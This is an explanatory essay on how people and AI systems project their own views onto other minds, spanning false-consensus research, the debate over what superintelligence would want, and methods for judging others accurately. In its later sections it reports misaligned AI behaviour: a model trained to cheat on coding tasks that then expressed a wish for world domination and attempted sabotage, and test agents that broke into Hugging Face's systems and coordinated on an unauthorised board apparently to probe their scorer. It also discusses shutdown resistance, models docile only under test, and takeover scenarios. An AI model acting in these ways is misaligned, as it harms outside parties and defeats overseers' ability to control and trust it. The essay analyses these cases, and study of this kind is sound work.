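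Participants in the GPT-4o experiment showed no sign of this stereotype. In their version of the guessing game, those predicting GPT-4o's choices gave an average of 48.6, and those predicting other humans' choices gave 48.5. The students, by contrast, had faced both kinds of opponent, which may have led them to look for a difference. Most of the students also came from quantitative subjects and may have known more about computers.

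### Expecting AI to find hard what people find hard

Earlier research examined what people think an AI system can do, not what they think it would choose. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI system that is good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence that it isn't. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples of how people generalise from a model's right and wrong answers across 79 tasks. They found that when mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model can do worse on the questions people choose to give it, because people trust it with the wrong ones. Rambachan explains in MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* that language models don't have the patterns of expertise that people do.

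Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people expect AI to struggle with the same problems as humans. On 414 school mathematics problems, ChatGPT got 82% right and people 67%, but the problems that were hard for people were no harder for ChatGPT. They then paid 222 people to predict whether a randomly chosen person would solve a problem, and 911 others to predict whether ChatGPT would. When the share of people who fail a problem was 10 points higher, predictions of success were 6.5 points lower for a person and 3.2 points lower for ChatGPT. Participants therefore relied on human difficulty about half as much when predicting ChatGPT's success as when predicting a person's, but they should have ignored it for ChatGPT.

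The way the AI was presented also affected which problems people gave it. In another experiment, 117 people repeatedly chose whether a human or an AI should solve a problem, and saw whether it succeeded. The AI was better at problems that people find hard and worse at those they find easy. When it had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants ended up giving it both kinds of problem, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box".

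People may also give up on a useful system because its mistakes seem inhuman. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents useless answers from a parenting chatbot. Some answers misread the question in a way a person might, such as explaining where to install a car seat when the user had asked which brand to buy. Others were further off the subject. When offered a link to the chatbot or a link to parenting articles, 49% of the parents who saw the more humanlike mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who saw the answers that were further off.

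Knowing what a system can do is not enough to predict what it will choose. A person may know exactly how well a chatbot calculates risks and still be wrong about which risks it will take. He and colleagues built on this work by turning from questions with correct answers to choices that depend on preferences.

### When a chatbot agrees with its user

Unlike a dog or an alien, a chatbot can answer questions about its views, so talking to it might correct a user's assumptions. But chatbots tend to agree with their users, a tendency AI researchers call sycophancy. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and raters may prefer answers that agree with them.

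Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, asked it to confirm that it wanted more people at Google to know this. A "yes" to such a question is weak evidence, because the question suggests the answer.

When a chatbot tends to agree with its users, its agreement is weak evidence that it shares their views, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a woman who opposes the death penalty thinks a chatbot is equally likely to oppose or support it when it doesn't know the user's opinion. She states her view, and the chatbot agrees. If it would agree with her 95% of the time if it already opposed the death penalty, and 80% of the time if it would otherwise have supported it, its agreement should raise her estimate that it opposes the death penalty from 50% to only 54%. If she instead assumes that a chatbot that supported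 the death penalty would agree with her only 10% of the time, as a frank friend might, she will raise her estimate to 90%. A man who supports the death penalty could tell the same chatbot his view, make the same assumption, and become just as confident that it shares his view.

Both users would be right to expect the chatbot to keep agreeing with them. Their mistake would matter if the chatbot had to make a decision without knowing their views, as GPT-4o did when it chose for an unknown user.

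If agreeable chatbots strengthen projection, people who use them should project more. He and colleagues found mixed evidence for this. People who had used a text chatbot had slopes about 0.08 higher than those who had not, but frequent users of AI tools had slightly lower slopes than infrequent users, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither comparison shows whether chatbots cause people to project more, because nobody assigned people to use chatbots or varied how much the chatbots agreed with them.

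### False consensus in language models

Choi, Hong and Kim (2024), in *People will agree what I think*, gave the four stories from the 1977 Stanford study to four language models, which newer ones have since superseded. They told each model to play 40 different college students in turn. Left to choose, the models mostly picked the same option for nearly every student, which left too few people on the other side to compare. The researchers therefore told the model which option its student had chosen, then asked what percentage of the public would agree. The table shows the gap, in points, between the estimates for the two assigned choices. The last column comes from the 1977 paper itself. (Choi and colleagues give the Stanford gap for the space program as 17.2 points, but that is the 1977 average over all four stories.)

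| Story | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | LLaMA 2 | Mixtral | Stanford students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket | 8.3 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 40.5 | 18.3 |
| Term paper | 0.3 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 0.9 | 21.5 |
| Traffic ticket | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 20.1 |
| Space program | 20.0 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 3.3 | 8.9 |

None of the 16 gaps is in the opposite direction, and 12 are statistically significant. However, the 40 imaginary students differed only in name, gender and nationality, so they are hardly 40 independent cases.

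People and models may show the same pattern for different reasons. A human student has friends, may want to feel normal, and pictures the scene in the supermarket, while the models had only a sentence telling them what they had chosen. The models may have learned from human writing that people who say they would do something often add that others would too. Choi and colleagues similarly suspect that models learned the effect from human data.

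The models' estimates may also shift toward whichever choice the prompt seems to favour. When the researchers added an argument against the assigned choice, Claude 3's gap for the supermarket story fell from 25.5 points to −29.5, and Mixtral's fell from 40.5 to −33.0. An irrelevant passage raised LLaMA 2's gap from 1.0 to 37.0. Krueger and Clement's students, by contrast, kept most of their gap after hearing that 20 people in a row had agreed to wear the sign. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step cut its gap for the space program story from 20.0 to 0.3. But asking it to reconsider its reasoning, as well as to reason step by step, raised its gap for the supermarket story from 8.3 to 24.5.

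The models' own choices allow a rough check on whether their leanings affected their estimates. When left to choose in the supermarket story, GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 always signed the release, while Claude 3 and Mixtral always refused. When told that they had signed, Claude 3 and Mixtral estimated that slightly more people would sign than GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 did, averaging 69% against 65%. When told that they had refused, Claude 3 and Mixtral estimated that about 36% would sign, compared with 52% for GPT-4 and 69% for LLaMA 2. Only the second result looks like projection, and four models are too few to settle the question.

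### Models that expect people to be rational

In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) asked five models to predict people's choices between gambles and compared the predictions with real choices on 9,831 problems. In a simple case, someone might choose between a guaranteed $5 and a 50% chance of $12. The gamble is worth $6 on average, but a person may still prefer the guaranteed $5.

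When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices had a correlation of 0.94 with the option worth more on average, compared with only 0.48 for people's real choices. The reasoning still raised the correlation between its predictions and people's choices from 0.48 to 0.61. When asked about monkeys instead, GPT-4o predicted less rational choices, which were closer to what humans had done.

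GPT-4o chose almost as rationally when the researchers told it to make the decision itself (0.90). The resemblance between its predictions for people and its own choices may reflect projection, or the model could be calculating which gamble is worth more in both cases. That calculation gives the same answer whoever is choosing and requires no preference of the model's own. Liu and colleagues also suggest that models learn from articles and books whose editors have removed many of the mistakes people make.

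People make a similar error, since they tend to interpret other people's choices as more rational than they are. In a second task, GPT-4o and human participants inferred what someone wanted from that person's choices, and their answers correlated at 0.97. GPT-4o may therefore have learned how people explain each other's behaviour, including what they get wrong.

The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* reports the same tendency in somewhat newer models. Researchers found that models including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick expected people to reason more strategically in the guessing game than people actually do. GPT-4o's choices in the 2025 experiment fit this finding. Its average guess was 24, but two-thirds of the human participants' average was about 34, so a player who expected less reasoning from people would have come closer.

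## Who is projecting in the dispute over what advanced AI will want?

Researchers could test people's predictions about GPT-4o by asking it to choose. Nobody can do that yet for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and people who argue about what it would want often accuse each other of projection. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think it would probably wipe out humanity, say optimists imagine human kindness in a mind with no reason to have it. The psychologist Steven Pinker says pessimists make the same mistake with human ambition. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang says Silicon Valley is afraid of a machine that behaves like one of its own companies.

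Someone who projects can still be right, so these accusations don't resolve the dispute by themselves. A prediction deserves more weight if someone can support it without relying on human motives, for instance by explaining what training would produce or which goals would be useful to almost any agent.

### Foxes that limit their own families

Yudkowsky's main example, in his 2008 essay *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, is of biologists who believed until the mid-1960s that predators limit their breeding to avoid running out of prey. Michael J. Wade later bred insects in the laboratory, repeatedly selecting the groups with the fewest adults. The adults evolved to eat eggs and larvae, especially female larvae.

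Someone who is asked how a crowded tribe should cope will think of smaller families, and probably never of eating other people's daughters. Yudkowsky's explanation is that human brains search for options humans might like, while natural selection has no such filter. The biologists defended their view that evolution would favour restraint with an elaborate theory in which groups of restrained predators did better than greedy ones, not by saying that they would favour it themselves. Yudkowsky thinks this theory was a rationalisation, and that people do the same with AI. When told that an AI may not think as they do, they look for a reason why any AI would have to.

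Wade's insects are evidence that the biologists' prediction was wrong, but not that wishful thinking caused the mistake. The biologists may simply have overestimated how strongly selection acts on groups. To show projection, someone would have to find that biologists who favoured small families were more likely than others to believe the theory.

A reader called J Thomas argued that Yudkowsky had himself projected his decency onto humanity in the essay, since societies short of resources have traditionally enslaved their neighbours rather than limit their own families. Yudkowsky replied that he had claimed only that his readers would not think of the cruel solution and that the biologists had not thought of it.

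In a draft of his 2008 chapter on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky (2006) cites an experiment by Barrett and Keil (1996). Their participants firmly believed that God can be in many places and attend to many things at once. Yet when they retold stories about God, they described him as being in one place and doing one thing at a time. Another group heard the same stories about Uncomp, a computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the earth. They made the same mistake, but to a lesser degree. People can therefore imagine a machine as human while believing that it isn't. But being in one place at a time is a limit on ability rather than a value, so the experiment doesn't show that people expect a computer to be kind.

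### Indifference instead of revenge

Yudkowsky and Soares also reject projection when it supports their own conclusion. One example in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is the idea that AI systems will turn on humanity because people made them work without pay. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a machine can be highly intelligent without the brain circuits that make humans resentful or vengeful.

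They are equally critical of people who expect AI to behave like a stereotypical machine, an error they call mechanomorphism. The chess champion Garry Kasparov said in 1989 that no machine would ever beat him, because he thought machines lacked imagination. In 1996 the computer Deep Blue sacrificed a pawn in a way he found "wonderful and extremely human", and in 1997 it beat him in a match. Deep Blue found its moves by searching huge numbers of positions. Kasparov had assumed that a machine would need human imagination to produce moves that humans would find imaginative.

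The AI that Yudkowsky and Soares fear would understand exactly what people wanted and not care. It would pursue strange aims acquired in training and might kill people as a side effect. Their fear is hard to explain as projection because such an AI resembles neither them nor any familiar human villain.

The accuracy of a prediction about what advanced AI will want depends on what training does. Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an interview with Soares, discusses the idea that AI systems are grown rather than crafted, so they may end up with drives that nobody chose. Human evolution is a precedent, since natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, yet people use contraception. This makes unintended goals plausible, but it doesn't show that they would usually be dangerous. Developers can also watch and adjust a model during training, and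 natural selection involves no such oversight.

### Jet planes and elephants

Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, writes that stories of AI disaster project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He finds it telling that many technologists never imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate anyone. He argues that humans have both intelligence and a desire for power because they are products of natural selection, which is competitive, and that an engineer could build intelligence without the desire for power. In Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots* (2018), Pinker compares the fear of AI to worrying that jet planes, because they fly better than eagles, will swoop down and seize our cattle.

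The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue much the same in *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), adding evidence from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while males often fight for dominance, though the males are not thought to be smarter. Orangutans are intelligent and mostly live alone. Zador and LeCun conclude that AI systems have no survival instinct, because they never had to evolve, and can serve whatever goals people set.

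The animals show that a creature can be intelligent without pursuing dominance. That is a good answer to anyone who argues that AI will conquer humans because humans conquered less intelligent creatures, as Hawking argued about aliens. But an AI with no survival instinct might still resist being switched off, because being off would prevent it from finishing its task. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Philosophers dispute how far this argument from instrumental goals extends, but it doesn't assume that the machine has the psychology of an alpha male.

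Pinker also responds to the fear that an AI would follow an order so single-mindedly that it caused a disaster, such as by turning everything, including people, into paperclips. He says this could happen only if people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine were foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. The machine would also have to be a genius that made elementary mistakes about what people meant. ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* quotes him calling such a system "artificially stupid".

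Pinker's point about mistakes fits badly with his own claim that intelligence doesn't determine goals. Understanding an order correctly takes intelligence, but caring about what the speaker wanted is a goal. A burglar understands that the owner wants to keep the silver and takes it anyway. If Pinker expects a sufficiently intelligent machine to respect our other interests because it understands them, he is open to Yudkowsky's charge of optimism.

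Pinker's point about testing doesn't have this problem, because it concerns engineers rather than machines. It is still uncertain, since it assumes engineers will notice dangerous behaviour in time and be able to stop it. He mentions HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which an astronaut disables with a screwdriver. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, Russell objects that people who propose switching off a superintelligent machine talk as if it were too stupid to think of that.

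Neither side's accusation of projection fits the other's best argument very well. Pinker, Zador and LeCun mainly predict that AI will have no goals except those people give it, not that it will be kind. Yudkowsky and Soares don't predict that it will crave power as humans do. *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* mentions a complaint that optimists tend not to engage with the pessimists' specific arguments. It also gives economist Robin Hanson's explanation that small groups with unusual beliefs develop a private language, which outsiders rarely bother to learn.

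### The strawberry-picking machine

Elon Musk once described a strawberry-picking AI that, as it improved itself, might decide to destroy civilisation and cover the planet with strawberry fields. Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, argued that this AI does what every technology startup wishes it could do. It pursues one goal without regard for the consequences, grows exponentially and destroys its competitors. He concluded that Silicon Valley had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image".

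Chiang says that Musk and Bill Gates expect an AI to stop at nothing because that was their own attitude in business. He also says that Mark Zuckerberg is fairly relaxed about AI. But Zuckerberg built Facebook, and Chiang cites its old motto, "Move fast and break things", as an example of ruthlessness. If executives project their own methods onto AI, Zuckerberg should be frightened too. Three men are far too few to confirm or refute the idea.

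The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) that anyone can find such resemblances. He parodied the method by claiming that physicists invented black holes because star physicists suck up their universities' resources, and that Watson and Crick imagined two intertwined molecules because they worked so closely together. He has also known amateur therapists who told a patient that her fears about her husband were really about herself, and who were shocked when the husband turned out to be abusing the children.

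Alexander adds that Bostrom, at Oxford, and Yudkowsky proposed the theory before Silicon Valley took an interest in it. That weakens Chiang's account of where the fear began, though an Oxford philosopher could also have had corporations in mind.

Several of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point, since Chiang was using the fear of AI to criticise capitalism. Chiang's later comments give this reading some support. In an interview described in Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, he said that fears of technology are mostly fears of how capitalism will use it. But in the 2017 essay Chiang also denies that the executives' fears reflect a real threat, and a criticism of capitalism cannot show that the threat is unreal.

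Chiang does offer two reasons that don't depend on anybody's motives. The first is that the idea of superintelligence is so vague that people could equally well imagine a kindly genie or a mathematician who only proves theorems. This is a fair objection to confident predictions of disaster, but it applies equally to confident predictions of safety. The second is that a truly intelligent machine would step back, as Chiang says most adults can, and ask whether covering the planet in strawberries was a good idea. But the machine would judge the plan by its own goals, so it might still conclude that the plan was excellent. Chiang seems to expect human good sense from the machine here, shortly before accusing others of seeing themselves in it.

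### Breeding and going feral

Zador and LeCun's argument depends on AI systems not having gone through natural selection. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks thinks they will go through it, and that this selection may already have begun. According to Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, he expects competition between corporations and militaries to spread the AI systems that help them win, and to make AI selfish and hungry for power. Hendrycks reaches the same conclusion as the films Pinker mocks, but he bases it on an argument about what causes such traits.

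The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich answer Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine* (2025). They accept that AI systems undergo a kind of selection, but compare it to the domestication of animals. Farmers chose to breed the more docile cattle. Companies likewise choose which models to keep and copy, and their customers want obedience. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could be very dangerous if they "went feral", that is, reproduced and competed without human supervision.

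Boudry returned to the subject in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), which discusses a new paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. They similarly distinguish humans breeding AI systems from AI systems evolving in the open, and warn that evolving AI could be dangerous long before it matched human intelligence, as viruses and bacteria are. Boudry thinks this danger is further off than they suggest. He also prefers arguments from natural selection to arguments from instrumental goals, because selection has already produced selfish creatures many times.

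This dispute is better than trading accusations because it depends on facts that people can investigate, especially who controls which systems get copied. But the comparison with domestication is only partly reassuring. Dog owners still misread their dogs' guilty look after thousands of years of domestication, and breeders can select only for what they can observe. Similarly, a company that keeps the models that behave well in its tests may keep some that are reliably docile and others that are docile only under test conditions.

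### A character made from human writing

Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that the space of possible minds is so large that it rules out anthropomorphic reasoning. Today's language models are not a random draw from that space, because they learn from a vast amount of human writing. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) recommend anthropomorphic reasoning about AI assistants. All three work at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude.

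They divide training into two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text. To predict what people will write or say next, it has to learn to simulate many kinds of character. In post-training, developers draw out one of these characters, the helpful assistant, and refine it. A person talking to a chatbot is dealing with something like a character in a story that the model is writing. If so, we can predict a good deal of the chatbot's behavior by asking what such a character would do.

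A surprising result provides some evidence for this. When Anthropic trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, Claude also began to express a desire for world domination and to attempt sabotage. On the persona account, the model had learned to play the sort of character who cheats, and it took on that character's other traits too. Envisioning, a website that tracks new technology, reports the same explanation for "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on insecure code makes it behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. Someone who thought of the model as a mere tool would have had little reason to expect either result.

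The result also shows that the character resembles villains in fiction, who often want to rule the world, more than real programmers who cut corners, who seldom do. So the human analogy can be informative without being reassuring. Yudkowsky and Soares say that it is wrong to assume "without further argument" that an AI would have humanlike emotions. The persona account provides an argument for expecting at least humanlike behaviour, including resentful behaviour if the character is resentful. It even makes Pinker's alpha-male robot a little more plausible, because a model's training data presumably includes many stories in which people imagined robots that way. Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories about good AI to the training data.

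Human-like speech is still weak evidence of human-like goals. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes how Claude once told the company's employees that it would deliver snacks in person, "wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie". Claude has no body and could not have done this, but it produced what a person in that position might say. A chatbot's claim to care about its user may arise in the same way. Anthropic can also point to research on the inner workings of models, which suggests that they represent their own behaviour in human-like terms. However, a representation of caring could belong to the character a model plays without determining what the whole system does.

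A writer can create a convincing character whose values differ from their own, as a novelist does when writing a murderer. The main disagreement is therefore about how far the assistant character controls the system. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 90% chance that the character values human life and a 5% chance that whatever else might control the system does. If the character is 90% likely to be in control, the overall chance that the system values human life is 81.5%, but if the character is only 50% likely to be in control, the chance is 47.5%. Two people can therefore agree that a chatbot seems kind and disagree about whether to trust it.

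According to Envisioning, Marks and colleagues leave open how much of AI behaviour their account explains, and whether it will still apply as developers change and expand post-training. This matters most for the systems that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. If developers train a model more by rewarding it for completing tasks and less by having it imitate people, it might come to resemble a human character less.

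### Do models have preferences of their own?

The opinions chatbots give might be scattered repetitions of their training material. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika, Dan Hendrycks and their colleagues tested whether models have more stable preferences. They had models choose between outcomes in many scenarios, then checked whether the choices fitted a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the model prefers it.

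Choices fit a utility function only if they are consistent. A model that prefers a holiday to a bicycle and a bicycle to a piano must also prefer the holiday to the piano. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, and the chance that random choices between them would fit a single ranking is about 1 in 10 million. The researchers found that models' choices became more consistent as the models became more capable. They also examined whether models value a gamble at the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities, as the standard theory of rational choice requires.

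These results are evidence against the view that models only repeat unrelated opinions, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the models' preferences are human. A machine that wanted only paperclips would also have consistent preferences, and GPT-4o's choices in He and colleagues' experiment were often unlike people's. Consistency also can't show whether the preferences belong to the assistant character or to something underlying it, because a well-written character is consistent too.

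Choosing an outcome in answer to a question is also different from working to bring it about, just as agreeing on paper to wear the sandwich board was different from wearing it. A model that chooses saving a forest over saving a museum when asked may do nothing for forests when it is booking flights or writing code.

Even so, the study casts doubt on Zador and LeCun's claim that an AI system will serve whatever goals people set. Mazeika and colleagues describe the preferences as emergent, meaning that developers did not explicitly program them, and argue that correcting a model's outward behaviour may not be enough to control them. If they are right, a system that did not evolve can still acquire goals that nobody intended. That would support part of Yudkowsky and Soares's case, but it would not show that the goals were hostile or that the model would do anything to achieve them.

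### What the Hugging Face agents seemed to want

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models. Agents are models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. OpenAI then let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the researchers spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises.

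noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents, all meant to stay isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack, and at least one refused because it judged the activity malicious.

Wijk and colleagues judged that the agents seemed to want mainly to understand the scorer, the program that graded their work. A reader of science fiction might instead guess that the agents wanted to escape or take control, and a teacher might guess that they wanted to steal the answers to the test.

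Pinker, Zador and LeCun could point out that nothing in this finding suggests a lust for power. But they expected AI without such a drive to stay under human command, and these agents attacked a company without having one. In 2018 Pinker reassured readers that no program had yet made a move towards taking over the lab. These agents didn't do that either, though they did far more than their developers had authorised. The incident fits Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction of strange actions that nobody asked for. It supports their larger claim less strongly, because agents that break rules while trying to understand a test are a long way from agents that would wipe out humanity.

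The persona account can also explain the incident. Students often try to work out what an examiner rewards, and human writing is full of people who break into systems out of curiosity. But the same account could have explained an attempt to steal the answers, or a refusal by all 1,200 agents, so this after-the-fact explanation deserves some suspicion.

The investigators were also interpreting other minds when they inferred what the agents wanted from records of what the agents wrote and did. Because the agents write in a language they learned from people, a human reader will naturally think of human curiosity when an agent writes that it is curious about the scorer. The records also had faults, since noze reports that 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed. Still, three people who read the evidence closely for six days have a much better basis for their conclusion than anyone who guesses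 from what a human hacker would want.

Their finding leaves open whether understanding the scorer was a final goal or an instrumental one. The agents may have acquired a general interest in how scorers work, perhaps because training had rewarded them for whatever scorers rated highly. Or they may have cared only about a high score and studied the scorer as a way to get one. In that case they would lose interest in any scorer that could not affect their results, while agents with a general interest would keep investigating it.

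## What makes judgements of other minds more accurate?

The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack worked out what the agents seemed to want from what they had written and done. It is easier to imagine being the other party, and people are often advised to do so. In *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), Eyal, Steffel and Epley asked 336 people whether this works. Each person read about one test of social understanding, such as recognising emotions in faces or guessing a partner's taste in films. About 68% expected people to do better at the test if they tried to imagine being the other person, and 16% expected them to do worse.

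### Imagining and asking

In 15 experiments by Eyal and colleagues, people tried to judge strangers' emotions from photographs, tell real smiles from fake ones or spot lies. Those told to adopt the stranger's perspective tried harder and took longer, but they were slightly less accurate than those who weren't (*d* = −0.26). In nine more experiments, most participants predicted the tastes or opinions of a partner or someone they had just met. Imagining the other person's view again didn't improve accuracy, and it slightly reduced accuracy on one of three measures.

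Trying to adopt another person's perspective did reduce one bias. In one puzzle, a girl called Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and goes outside, and her sister moves it to a red one. People who tried to adopt Vicki's perspective thought it less likely that she would look in the red container first. Projecting less was bound to help here, because the puzzle gives readers knowledge that Vicki lacks. It is also bound to help in studies of pairs such as buyers and sellers, or Republicans and Democrats, which researchers choose because they disagree. When two people may or may not agree, projecting less helps only if people replace projection with something more accurate, and what they imagined was apparently no more accurate.

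A final experiment, with 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average, compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking about it. One partner predicted, on a seven-point scale, how far the other would agree with 20 statements, such as "I have somewhat old-fashioned tastes and habits". Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements.

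| What the predictor did first | Average error in scale points | Predictions exactly right, out of 20 | Predictions they thought were exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy they liked | 1.46 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 1.71 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about the even-numbered statements | 1.15 | 7.4 | 14.5 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered statements | 1.21 | 6.4 | 13.5 |
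| Asked about all the statements | 0.88 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Random guessing would get about three answers exactly right. Asking a partner helped only with the statements the couple had discussed, because the statements were unrelated and an answer to one revealed little about the others.

People unsurprisingly predicted better after hearing the answers, though they still had to turn a conversation into numbers. More surprisingly, the last column shows that predictors who had done badly were about as confident as those who had done well. The number they thought they had right correlated at only 0.15 with the number they actually had right, which could be due to chance. *Through a looking glass, darkly*, a review of research on how people judge other minds, similarly concludes that people seem largely unable to tell when they are using an effective method.

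Predictors who had asked about every statement also gave answers closer to their own opinions, with a correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.35 for people who used any strategy they liked. By that measure they projected more, yet they were more accurate, presumably because their partners agreed with them more often than they would have guessed. Advising them simply to project less would have made their predictions worse.

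In *Be Mindwise*, Epley argues that imagining the other side's perspective can deepen a conflict between opponents, and that asking and listening work better.

### Considering the opposite

Krueger and Clement's warning, which told students which way people usually err, did not reliably reduce projection, but a more specific instruction might. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) argued that several biases arise because people fail to think of possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. In one experiment, participants weighed new evidence on a social issue, and in another, they tested an impression of someone's personality. Telling participants to consider the opposite, or giving them materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable, reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

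Neither experiment was about consensus estimates. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer provide closer evidence. They gave experts a number as a starting point for an estimate, and the number influenced the experts less when they listed arguments against it. If people project partly because they start from their own view and adjust too little, listing reasons why others might choose differently should reduce projection. But the experts were arguing against a number somebody else had supplied, and people may find it harder to argue against their own choice.

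Considering the opposite is also limited to the alternatives people think of. If the biologists who expected predators to limit their own breeding had tried it, they would probably have thought of predators that breed without limit, but they might still not have thought of insects that eat larvae.

### Averaging biased guesses

Other methods leave each person's bias alone and make use of it afterwards. In *You know what's on our shopping list*, Nelson (2014) surveyed 397 people about 18 supermarket items. For each item, people said whether they had bought it on their last trip and estimated how many of the other people in the survey had. (Half of them answered about their next trip instead, which made little difference.) Buyers gave higher estimates than non-buyers for all 18 items. The true figure for laundry detergent was 42%, but buyers estimated 69% and non-buyers 29%. Yet when Nelson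 averaged everyone's estimates for each item, the averages correlated at 0.95 with the true figures.

The detergent figures suggest how this can happen. If the 42% of people who bought detergent estimate that 69% did, and the other 58% estimate 29%, the average estimate is about 46%, only 4 points too high. If more people had bought detergent, more would have given the higher estimate, and the average would have risen even if nobody knew that detergent was more popular.

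In Dawes's formula, the average estimate is (*nm* + *p*)/(*n* + 1), where *p* is the true share. If *n* is 2 and everyone's first guess, *m*, is 50%, an item that 80% of people bought gets an average estimate of 60%, and an item that 20% bought gets 40%. These averages are too close to 50%, but they are in the right order. If nobody projected, both items would get 50%, and nobody could tell from the averages which was more popular.

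Shoppers have some idea of what other people buy, so Nelson's participants did not have to rely on projection alone. A correlation of 0.95 shows that the averages rose and fell with the true figures, but not that they matched them.

### Rewarding honest answers

In 2004, Dražen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, a payment scheme that encourages honest answers when nobody can check them. People give their own answer and predict how others will answer. They earn points for accurate predictions and for giving an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted.

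Telling the truth is the best strategy in this scheme because people who hold a view should expect more agreement with it than others do. Suppose a student would wear the sandwich board and, knowing nothing else about her peers, expects 67% of them to wear it too. She expects those who would refuse to predict only 33%, so she expects the average prediction to be two-thirds of 67% plus one-third of 33%, or about 56%. That is below 67%, so she expects "I would wear it" to be more common than people predict, and "I would refuse" to be less common. She should therefore answer truthfully, and by the same reasoning so should a student who would refuse.

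*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (2013) tested the scheme by asking people which items they recognised from a set that included fakes. People whose pay depended on their truth serum scores claimed to recognise fewer fakes, even when they could also earn money by exaggerating. The scheme worked better than a solemn oath, and people seemed to learn to respond to the payments without an explanation. Although it can make answers more honest, it can't give people knowledge they lack.

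### When the majority is wrong

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, use the same two questions to find the correct answer when most people are wrong. They choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than respondents predicted. Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, but the capital is Harrisburg.

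Prelec and colleagues explain the rule with a model in which everyone knows how people would vote in two possible worlds. If Philadelphia were the capital, 20 out of 21 people would vote yes, compared with two-thirds if it were not. Before consulting their own memory, everyone thinks there is a 7 in 12 chance that it is the capital.

A person whose memory suggests yes raises her estimate of that chance to two-thirds. She therefore expects the share of yes votes to be 2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3, which is 6/7. A person whose memory suggests no lowers his estimate to one-sixth and expects 1/6 × 20/21 + 5/6 × 2/3, which is 5/7. The true share is two-thirds. Both predictions are too high because both people give some weight to the possibility that Philadelphia is the capital, so "no" is more popular than they predicted.

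The model also covers a question that most people get right, whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | No | Yes |
| Share who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Yes voters' confidence in their answer | 67% | 67% |
| No voters' confidence in their answer | 83% | 83% |
| Yes votes that yes voters predict | 86% | 50% |
| Yes votes that no voters predict | 71% | 25% |
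| Average prediction of yes votes | 81% | 42% |

The votes and the confidence are identical for the two questions, so no method that uses only those can get both right. The predictions differ between the questions, and although they show a false consensus effect on both, the rule works without correcting for it.

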